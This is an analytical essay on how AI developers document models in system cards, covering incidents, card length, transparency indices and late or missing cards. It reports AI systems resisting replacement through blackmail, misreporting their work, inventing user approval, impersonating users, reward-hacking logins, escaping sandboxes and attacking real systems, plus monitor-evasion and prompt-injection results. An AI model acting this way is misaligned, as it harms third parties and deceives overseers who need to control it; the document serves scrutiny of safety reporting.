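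On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the card's description of the safeguard and recorded the change in a changelog. Readers can learn from the changelog that an earlier version existed, but they have to rely on people such as Willison for its wording. Anthropic could have kept the old passage in an appendix, which would have left a complete record of what it planned and why it changed its mind.

### Failures that developers provoke

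The best-known failure disclosed in any card is in the Claude 4 system card, published in May 2025. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails suggesting that the company would soon replace it with a new model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In many runs, it threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement, and it did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new model shared its values.

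Anthropic explained that it had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and that Opus 4 preferred to plead its case honestly when it could. The 84% blackmail rate comes from an extreme, invented situation, and the rate in ordinary use should be far lower. The finding still matters because a well-aligned model would not resort to blackmail even when its other options ran out.

The card did not establish whether only one model behaved this way. The following month, Anthropic published a separate study that tested 16 models from several companies and included code that others could run. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues recall in a 2026 follow-up that models from across the industry sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The follow-up adds four more failures from simulations, in which AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts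 to influence what happened later, and coached whistleblowers. Readers of the card could interpret the original result, but they needed the later study to repeat it.

In the September card, Anthropic also discloses how often a model's final report on a task contradicts what the model did. On a shared set of training tasks, it found clear-cut cases in 0.59% of attempts by Opus 4.6 and 0.18% by Mythos 5.1. The check ignores doubtful cases, so the true rates may be higher.

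### Incidents in training and internal use

Developers provoke failures in tests deliberately, whereas incidents are unplanned. An incident can happen in training, in the company's own use of a model, after release, or when a test affects the real world. Readers need to know what caused an incident, how the developer noticed it and what the developer changed in response, so that they can look for the same problem in their own systems.

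The September card describes a problem in training. Anthropic teaches its models to use a computer by giving them tasks on simulated desktops. A few of these tasks began at a login screen but did not provide a password. A model that guessed a common password could continue and earn a higher reward, so the training encouraged guessing. Staff noticed this fairly early in the run, when they read some of the attempts themselves.

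They then tested the models on desktops that had not caused the problem in training. Every production Claude model they tested tried to guess or find login details in 100% of cases. Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways of tampering with the simulated computer in about 20% of cases.

Anthropic audited all of its computer-use environments and found that about half either rewarded such tricks or allowed them. It removed those environments from future training until it can fix them, and added tasks that discourage the behaviour. It said its checks had failed because it had tested the environments with older models that were too weak to find the tricks, and had not rechecked old environments after improving its process. It has since learned that a weaker model can find many more of the tricks if it gets extra computing time and the right instructions.

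Another developer could use this account to check its own training without knowing more about Anthropic's. But the remedy applies only to later models, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 with the habit.

Anthropic found other problems when it monitored its own staff's conversations. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before the model could delete something, and the model invented a quotation from the user giving that approval. In another, it started a second AI agent and gave it instructions while pretending to be the user. An automatic safeguard blocked the resulting action. Such workarounds appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, similar to the rate it had reported for Opus 5. But Anthropic doesn't say how many responses it monitored. At a rate just below 0.01%, ten million responses would include nearly a thousand cases.

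The card also describes an incident at an outside tester. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used a flaw in the tester's setup to read files outside the sandbox, the sealed environment it was supposed to stay in. The tester found that Fable 5 had done the same thing earlier, and fixed the flaw. Anthropic rated the incident low severity because the model did not hide what it was doing or change anything outside the test.

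Anthropic then had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal messages. According to the review, staff had grouped the sandbox incident with two similar observations that the draft did not describe individually. Anthropic replied that both observations came from outside partners, that it would need the partners' permission to say more, and that it considered the observations less serious. Agreements with third parties can therefore keep an incident out of a card even when the developer is willing to discuss it.

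Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed other lapses. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an unnoticed eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, which made its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons look too favourable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a route to several models, open for weeks, that for about two of those weeks gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological misuse. Anthropic closed the route the day it found out, and nobody took the model itself or any customer data.

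In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) says Anthropic also admitted to training directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run and to not monitoring some unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources. He had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed so much that it did not have to.

Such problems fit better in a risk report than in a card because they concern the whole company rather than one release. Some models never get a card. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic does not intend to release an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. A company that published only cards would have no regular occasion to report what such a model did.

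### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened in the kind of test that developers run to fill a card's cybersecurity section. Anthropic raised its rating for alignment risk in the August Risk Report because of them, but the public first learned of them from separate disclosures, beginning with OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed nine days later, and then the UK government's AI Security Institute published its *Incident Report* (2026). After the Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident of its own in a longer assessment of what had gone wrong.

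| Models | What happened | First public account |
|---|---|---|
| Several OpenAI models | They escaped from a test environment and got into systems at Hugging Face | OpenAI, 21 July |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model | They broke into systems at three organisations, starting in April | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | They took 19 unauthorised actions on the internet in late July | UK AISI, 4 August |
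| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems in January | Anthropic's later assessment |

Anthropic's incidents happened because a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They were working on capture-the-flag challenges, and their instructions didn't limit where they could look. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed before the registry removed it. The internal model broke into a company's application but stopped after identifying the company as real.

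Anthropic started looking for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, found three incidents within a day, and published its account within a week. The affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. The search had missed some runs, and Anthropic later discovered the January incident while collecting records for METR, which is conducting an independent investigation. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

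In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept saying that everything was simulated. It later revised this view, deciding that it had trusted those statements too much. When staff replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same pieces of evidence one at a time, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

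Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It looked for the origin of the bias in the model's training and found no single cause. Readers could learn from the first account about a fault to fix in their test environments, and from the second they could also learn that a model's own explanation of its behaviour may be wrong.

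In a warning for other developers, the assessment reports that a monitor Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor looks for dangerous behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and it concluded from that reasoning that the systems were not real. The cyber filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three original incidents, but Anthropic had switched such filters off in the tests to measure the models' full ability.

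Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes some of the remedies. The company has strengthened its monitoring and test environments and added a test in which a badly configured exercise has no legitimate solution. Outside partners must now meet certain requirements before they test unreleased models without cyber filters.

UK AISI's report is shorter but covers cause, detection and remedy just as clearly. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools. It had not told them to leave real people alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Mythos 5 then tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute's security team noticed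 unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

The institute also published the number of runs, which many incident reports leave out. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These figures don't reliably estimate how often either model would overstep again, because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The institute is now restricting internet access, adding monitoring that can stop a running test, and checking that its tasks have a legitimate solution.

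In the Risk Report, Anthropic argues that it would probably notice if its models were badly misaligned, partly because it monitors them. Thezvi replies that Anthropic's incidents included real break-ins that the company failed to notice until another company's disclosure prompted it to look. He overstates when he says that the models had open internet access in all 141,006 runs, since Anthropic gave that as the number of runs in which they might have obtained access. But he is right that monitoring provides little reassurance about records it never examines.

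The September card mentions these incidents only briefly. Anthropic writes in it that external evaluators caught them, which is not quite accurate because Anthropic had found the first three itself. Readers who want to learn from the incidents need the separate reports. Anthropic now plans to publish findings about its models' behaviour regularly outside its cards.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic has since built tests based partly on the Hugging Face incident. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.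 The result for Astra is more reassuring the more cases the test included.

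## How depth varies between developers and over time

Anthropic's cards have grown from a few pages to several hundred in two years. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers, reports six pages of tests in the card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 pages in the card for Claude Mythos Preview. Other companies' cards vary widely in length, and some developers have only recently started publishing substantial ones.

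### How long the cards are

| Developer | Model | Date of card | Length or form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 6 pages of tests |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 pages |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | A brief card and a separate safety report |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 pages |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 pages |
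| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 pages, later 317 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | The first extensive card for a Grok model |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 212 pages |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 28,000 words |

The count for Opus 4.6 comes from *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (ypyl, 2026), and the count for Opus 4.7 comes from *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (All Things How). The Fable 5 card had 319 pages when thezvi reviewed it in June, and the corrected version ends on page 317.

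The word count for Astra comes from *Model Cards*, a Free Systems website that compares 28 models from nine developers. For the same project, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*. Astra's is the longest of OpenAI's in the collection but a little shorter than the average system card there, which has 30,700 words. The 22 documents average about 21,600 words each (about 476,000 in total), so those that developers call model cards must be much shorter than the system cards.

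In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. He had drawn a similar contrast in November 2025 in *Claude Opus 4.5*, where he wrote that Google gave a brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro while Anthropic produced a 150-page document. But he complained that both companies described some tests as informative and then withheld the results. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had been six pages long.

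Publishing several hundred pages per model is therefore Anthropic's habit rather than an industry norm. There is a good case for keeping it. In the Opus 4.6 card, for example, the first answers to the staff survey were less reassuring than the summary, and only a detailed section showed this. A shorter card might have included only the summary.

Long cards also take a long time to read. Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.7, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 total 763 pages and came out within five months, during which the company also released three other models. Even thezvi, who reviews these documents in great detail, said that with 319 pages he had to skip some material.

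### What fills the pages

Anthropic's September 2026 card is about a third shorter than its June 2026 card. Their contents pages show where Anthropic made the cuts.

| Part of the card | Fable 5, pages | Fable 5.1, pages |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, contents and introduction | 14 | 13 |
| Tests under Anthropic's safety framework | 42 | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 12 | 14 |
| Refusals and everyday safety | 18 | 18 |
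| Misuse and hijacking of AI agents | 11 | 13 |
| Alignment | 119 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 34 | 27 |
| General capabilities | 56 | 40 |
| Appendix | 11 | 7 |
| **Total** | **317** | **212** |

More than a quarter of the June card covers general capabilities, such as coding and legal work, or model welfare, the question of whether the model has interests that deserve care. Most of those pages are not relevant to safeguards against misuse. Two-thirds of the reduction came from the alignment section, while the sections on cybersecurity and agents grew slightly.

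Some of the cuts removed useful evidence. In June, Anthropic used six pages to describe five cases in which Mythos 5 did worse than a human researcher. In one, the model reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a person's work to avoid a second review. Such cases help readers judge Anthropic's claim that the model is well below the level of its engineers. In September, Anthropic made the same claim about Mythos 5.1 but described the model's shortcomings in only about a page.

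The shorter card also contains one of the most useful passages in either document, Anthropic's account of the training tasks that encouraged password guessing. The account is only about three pages long.

Both cards end with a list of websites that Anthropic blocked during a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, because the model might have found the answers there. Few people will read the list, but another team would need it to repeat the test closely.

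### Two cards on monitorability

OpenAI's Astra card is much shorter than Anthropic's Fable 5 card, but it has 28 pages on the monitorability of a model's written reasoning, compared with seven in Anthropic's.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 28 | 7 |
| Groups of tests | Monitoring in ordinary conditions; control over written reasoning; evading a monitor; tests by UK AISI | Control over written reasoning; tests devised by Guan and colleagues; tests by UK AISI |
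| Longest part | Evading a monitor, about 12 pages | No part longer than about three pages |
| Breakdown of results | Overall findings, then about six pages on individual test environments | One short section for each group |

The cards have a similar number of test groups and share two subjects, so they would score almost equally on a checklist, but they differ in detail. OpenAI breaks down its results by test environment, which can show where monitoring works and where it fails, whereas an overall average can hide a serious weakness in one kind of task.

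The page counts also depend on where each company draws the boundaries between sections. Just before its monitorability section, Anthropic has eight pages on related skills, such as completing a hidden task unnoticed or keeping a password secret. If these count, the gap shrinks to 28 pages against Anthropic's 15.

A card can explain its results briefly. By September, Anthropic had cut the monitorability section to about three pages, only on whether the model can control what it writes in its reasoning, but it told readers how to interpret the result. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling its reasoning and at completing covert tasks, and Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI includes a section of takeaways after its tests in ordinary conditions. Readers need such explanations as well as the scores, and they cannot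 tell from the page count or the number of tests whether a card has them.

### Information spread over several documents

A card's length also depends on what the developer has published elsewhere. Comparing only Google's model card with one of Anthropic's cards makes Google look less open than it is, because Google publishes its full safety results in a separate report.

OpenAI covers some later models, such as GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in addenda or separate cards that rely on earlier ones. It published its GPT-6.2 card both as a PDF and as a set of web pages, with separate pages for the change log, each group of capability tests and the safeguards. The separate pages make it easier to find one result but harder to see how much material the card contains.

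Anthropic also splits its material between documents. The September card has only three pages on alignment risk because it only updates the main argument, which is in the August Risk Report, so readers need both documents to get the whole argument. The November card follows the same arrangement, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes its alignment risk section as a "delta", meaning a list of changes to an earlier assessment.

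### The AI Transparency Atlas

Counting the topics that a card covers avoids some of the problems with counting pages. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, did this in three ways. They first compared documents from five leading developers and noted what each emphasised:

| Model | What the documentation emphasises |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 3 | Training data, architecture, energy use and frontier safety |
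| xAI's Grok 4.1 | Refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous dual-use knowledge |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Environmental footprint, safeguards, critical risks and fine-tuning |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Outside red teaming, biological and cyber risk, deception and protections around the model |
| Anthropic's Claude 4.5 | Risks from agents, alignment, the model's internal workings and its welfare |

They then checked 100 cards from Hugging Face for 11 topics, and recorded whether each card covered a topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its test metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% addressed safety evaluation and about 60% addressed bias, though often only briefly. Interpretability appeared in about 20%.

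A caption in the paper says that safety-critical topics "often fall below 50%" in these cards, but the text reports a figure below half only for interpretability. More accurately, developers often mention safety but seldom describe it in depth. The cards also cover ordinary shared models, most of them far less powerful than GPT-5 or Claude, so the percentages are not evidence about frontier cards.

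The 100 cards were hard to compare because developers organised them differently. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 section names, including 97 for usage information, 52 for evaluation and eight for the licence.

For the third part, they built an automated system that scored 50 models for less than $3 in total. It searched the web for information on each topic in a fixed list, and three language models rated the information as detailed, superficial or missing. The majority rating determined the points. Safety evaluation (25% of the total) and critical risks such as biological weapons (20%) carried the most weight.

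The 50 models lost the most points on deception, losing 148 of the 200 available (four per model), or 74%. They lost 62% of the available points on hallucinations and 58% on child safety tests.

xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta each scored around 80%. xAI's result is surprising, because Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, which came out several months later, as the first Grok model with an extensive card. The automated system also searched blog posts and other web pages, which may explain part of the difference. But it mainly checked whether a company had written something specific on each topic. Two pages and fifty pages on jailbreaks could both count as "detailed". The paper is also inconsistent about its own method, since it refers to 23 scored items while its scoring scheme lists 36.

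### Cards for open-weight models

A good card is especially important for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because the original developer can no longer filter requests or monitor its use. Developers who build on the model have to add their own protections, and they need to know what it might do.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. Only 106 referred to an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may not do with a model. They also searched the cards for terms related to risks identified by the US standards agency NIST, and found terms about information security in 288 cards, about chemical, biological,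 radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and about bias in 183.

The number of such terms in a card depended mostly on who had made the model. Meta's and Google's cards tended to use many. Among Chinese developers, Alibaba used few in the cards for its Qwen models, while DeepSeek's cards ranged from sparse to extensive. Differences in downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation between cards, which suggests that developers don't feel much pressure to document a model better when it becomes popular.

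The effect of the developer arises partly because companies often use the same template for many versions of a model. Qwen models made up about 19% of the sample, and with templates reused this way, the 500 cards represent far fewer than 500 separate decisions about what to disclose.

Word counts are also a poor measure of a card's quality. A card gets credit for a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" even if it describes no test. Chae and colleagues found many warnings like this, with no account of how the developer had tested the model, what had gone wrong or which attacks had weakened its protections. Readers of such a card can't interpret the risk and have no test to repeat. Many cards also don't disclose whether the developer trained the model on another model's output, which could have passed on that model's tendencies and weaknesses.

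Information missing from a model card is sometimes published elsewhere. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the cards nor the licences refer to it, so someone who downloads the model may never see it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, is the best-known measure of company openness. It scores each developer out of 100 on how much it discloses about its main model, including the model's training data, risks and economic effects. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.

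Part of that fall may come from a change in the scoring. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* explains that the 2025 edition was the first to update the original criteria, so scores from the two years are not strictly comparable. Some individual drops were still large, such as Meta's from 60 to 31.

The 13 companies formed three groups, scoring around 75, 35 and 15 points (Stanford, 2025). IBM scored highest. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the Index were all in the middle group. According to the Index, this is because big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

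A company can publish some of the longest safety documents in the industry and still get a mediocre score, because the Index also covers matters that cards hardly discuss. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports the widest gap in "upstream" disclosure, which covers what goes into building a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points there, on average, as the other nine. Business customers may ask harder questions about training data because they could face legal trouble over it, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

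Meta's results show how much a score depends on the questions asked. Meta scored around 80% in the AI Transparency Atlas and 31 out of 100 in the Index, both published in late 2025. The Atlas assigns 45% of its points to safety evaluation and critical risks, while the Index covers more of the company's business.

The Index indicates that companies generally disclose that they have tested their models for dangerous capabilities, but reveal less about their methods, whether outsiders were involved and whether anyone could reproduce the results. They also say little about train-test overlap, or how many test questions the model may have seen in training. Reed and colleagues found similar gaps when they applied STREAM to individual biology tests.

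### Why cards are hard to compare

Even two detailed cards may have few results that readers can compare. According to Campsie and colleagues, developers often run different tests, and when they run the same one, they may use different versions, subsets of tasks, tools or reasoning effort. Replacing a test can be reasonable, because companies often write a new one when the old ones no longer measure the abilities or risks that concern them. But the new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

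The benchmarks in Anthropic's cards changed quickly between June and September 2026. Anthropic moved from version 2.1 to version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, and from OSWorld-Verified to OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary desktop software. It also adopted second versions of three other benchmarks. Several tests that had sections in June, such as the science questions of GPQA Diamond, no longer do. Anthropic can run older Claude models on a new version of a benchmark to keep its own results comparable over time, but readers can't work out a rival model's score on the new version from a card that reports its score on the old one.

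Anthropic usually takes other companies' scores from their own publications or from public leaderboards, and runs only some of the tests itself. Neighbouring scores in a chart may therefore come from teams that gave their models different tools or amounts of time. As the RE-Bench results for Claude Sonnet 3.6 showed, two teams can get very different scores from the same model.

One card can also cover two products, as with Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, and Anthropic chooses which to test depending on the subject. Readers who compare a rival's public model with Mythos 5.1 may be comparing it with a product most people can't use.

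Claims about alignment are even harder to compare. OpenAI described Astra as its "most aligned model", which compares it only with OpenAI's earlier models. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic claimed more broadly that Mythos 5 behaved better than other developers' models, and included a comparison using its auditing tool, Petri. Running the same audit on every model removes many differences in settings. But Anthropic developed both the audit and one of the models compared, and its models may do well partly because it trains them to avoid the kinds of misbehaviour it knows how to test for.

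An outside tester doesn't have that conflict. UK AISI examined the monitorability of both Astra and Mythos 5, and each developer reported the findings in its own card. If the institute used the same tasks and settings for both models and published the results together, readers would have a direct comparison that neither company could provide alone.

Free Systems condensed the documents into a trading-card format to make the existing evidence easier to use. Each card has a few scores and a short description, and visitors can compare models and look for gaps in what developers report. The card for Astra, for example, includes a score of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, and a note that the model still leaves a lot of work unfinished in tests of business processes. A card is much easier to read than 28,000 words, but it has little room for test conditions, so anyone who wants to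 know whether two scores are comparable has to go back to the original documents.

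## Late and missing cards since 2025

Between February and July 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI each released at least one major model without a card, although all three had made public promises about safety reporting. The table lists these cases and three Grok models that xAI released in 2026. The trade press reported that two of these, Grok 4.5 and 4.6, also had no card.

| Model | First public access | First card | Delay | Reason the developer gave |
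|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | Access was limited at first |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025; longer report in late June | 22 days; about three months | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | Some test results after 30 days | "Not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | None |
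| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | Date unclear | Unclear | None |
| xAI's Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None, by the card's own date | – |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Date unclear | Unclear | None |

### What the companies had promised

In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other leading companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, which published them in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In May 2024, 16 organisations signed a second set at a summit in Seoul. xAI signed only the second set.

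| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | General-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones |
| What to publish | A report on each significant new public release | How the company assesses and manages severe risks, and what part outsiders play |
| What companies may leave out | Dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to publish | Details that would raise risk, or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit |
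| Deadline for reporting on a model | None | None |

The White House text is more specific about what the report should cover, which includes the safety tests the company ran, the model's important limitations, its effects on matters such as fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. But it is unclear which models the text applies to, because "current" could refer to July 2023 or to the day of each release. The best models in July 2023 included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so almost every leading model of 2025 qualifies under the first reading. Under the second, a model qualifies only if it beats everything else on the market when it is released.

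The Seoul text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers more models because it includes those that only match the best existing ones. However, it doesn't explicitly require a separate report for each release. The signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model, to be publicly transparent about how they did so, and to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved, "if at all". They also endorsed the existing practice of publicly reporting models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.

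### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental for free. It advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published nothing about safety tests. The newsletter Transformer called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people make biological weapons. Google's model was supposedly better than theirs, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it was also more dangerous.

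Google gave two explanations for the missing card. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A day later, the head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no card because Google considered the release "experimental". The campaign group PauseAI records this second explanation in its timeline of the case, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*.

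Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, three weeks after the model's launch, and by then was calling the model a "preview". The card has a full page of benchmarks comparing the model's capabilities with those of its rivals. The safety results take up five lines and are all relative to the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the rate at which the model broke Google's content rules in text conversations fell by 3.6 percentage points. Google didn't publish the rates themselves, so the rate could have fallen from 4% to 0.4% or from 40% to 36.4%.

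The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card contained no dangerous-capability results. Google listed tests under its safety framework among the evaluations it had carried out, and said that a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, described the card as "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports his suggestion that either Google had not finished testing, or it had finished and was holding the results back until everyone could use the model.

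The second explanation fits Google's statements better. Google wrote in the card that it ran its evaluations before release and that its internal safety council reviewed the data. It also planned to publish a detailed technical report only once per model family, after general availability. But the card describes the preview, so "before release" could mean before 16 April rather than 25 March. In its statement to Fortune, Google mentioned development and assurance evaluations but not the tests under its safety framework, so Bankston's first explanation is still possible.

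On 28 April, Google added a mention of "third party external testers" to the card without naming them. It published a longer report in late June. Reed and colleagues later graded the card's biology reporting using the version dated 27 June, 94 days after the public first got access to the model.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, with the dates of the tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested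 its models, including Gemini 2.5.

Google's defence is partly right. Neither set of commitments has a deadline, so a late report doesn't technically violate either. PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment, and Google says it did assess them. The case against Google is stronger on the content of its April card, which omitted most of the information specified in the White House commitments. Google didn't argue that publishing the dangerous-capability results would be irresponsible.

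PauseAI also charged that Google didn't explain the role of governments, which was fair at the time. Google had not answered reporters' direct questions about the British institute in April, and it named the institute only after the lawmakers complained. The British government put little pressure on the company. On 7 July, several weeks before the letter, a minister told Parliament that the government expected signatories to stand by their agreements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

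### Deep Research

OpenAI launched Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025, at first only for Pro subscribers. The next day, it added a note to its announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), saying that it had tested the underlying model, an early version of o3, and rated it "Medium" risk. It also promised to publish a system card when it extended access to the cheaper Plus plan. It did both on 25 February.

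OpenAI used part of those 23 days for further safety testing, which is a good reason to begin with a small group. But the Pro users were already customers rather than testers, and the note of 3 February did not mention two important points in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). The company reported there that the model was its first to reach Medium risk in cybersecurity, and warned that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats.

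The card also includes results that mattered to users. Deep Research reads web pages written by strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection. One kind of attack using images succeeded in 5 of 27 attempts before OpenAI added protections, and in 1 of 38 in the released version. Most of the other attacks failed every time, so the evidence early users lacked was largely reassuring. But OpenAI also warned that real attacks might be more sophisticated than its tests, and early users would have benefited from knowing that too.

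### GPT-4.1 and the Safety Evaluations Hub

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI reasoned that models such as o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Those two models came out with a system card on 16 April, so when GPT-4.1 launched, OpenAI was comparing it partly with models that the public could not yet use.

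A sensible argument for the decision is that if o3 was better than GPT-4.1 at every dangerous skill, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, then GPT-4.1 should have been below the threshold too. But general benchmarks don't show that o3 was better at all of those skills. OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so readers could not rely on GPT-4o's older assessment.

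The argument doesn't extend to safeguards, because a weaker model can be easier to jailbreak or more willing to answer harmful questions, and the only way to find out is to test it. On 14 May 2025, OpenAI published some results from such tests on its new Safety Evaluations Hub, a website with test scores for several of its models. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* mentions GPT-4.1 among them. OpenAI said the hub contained "a subset" of its safety results and promised to update it periodically.

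The hub's four groups of tests cover harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations, and whether a model follows the right instructions when different sources conflict, according to *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking*. None covers biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. Users of GPT-4.1 waited 30 days for this basic information on how it behaves. A hub like this makes it easier to follow scores over time, but it doesn't replace the part of a card that explains why the developer considers a model safe to release.

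### Grok 4

xAI unveiled Grok 4 in a livestream late on 9 July 2025 and claimed top benchmark scores for it, as reported in Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world* (2025). It published no card and didn't reply when Fortune asked whether one existed. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, also quotes his questions about which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for stronger safeguards. Marks worked for a competitor, but these are questions that any card should answer.

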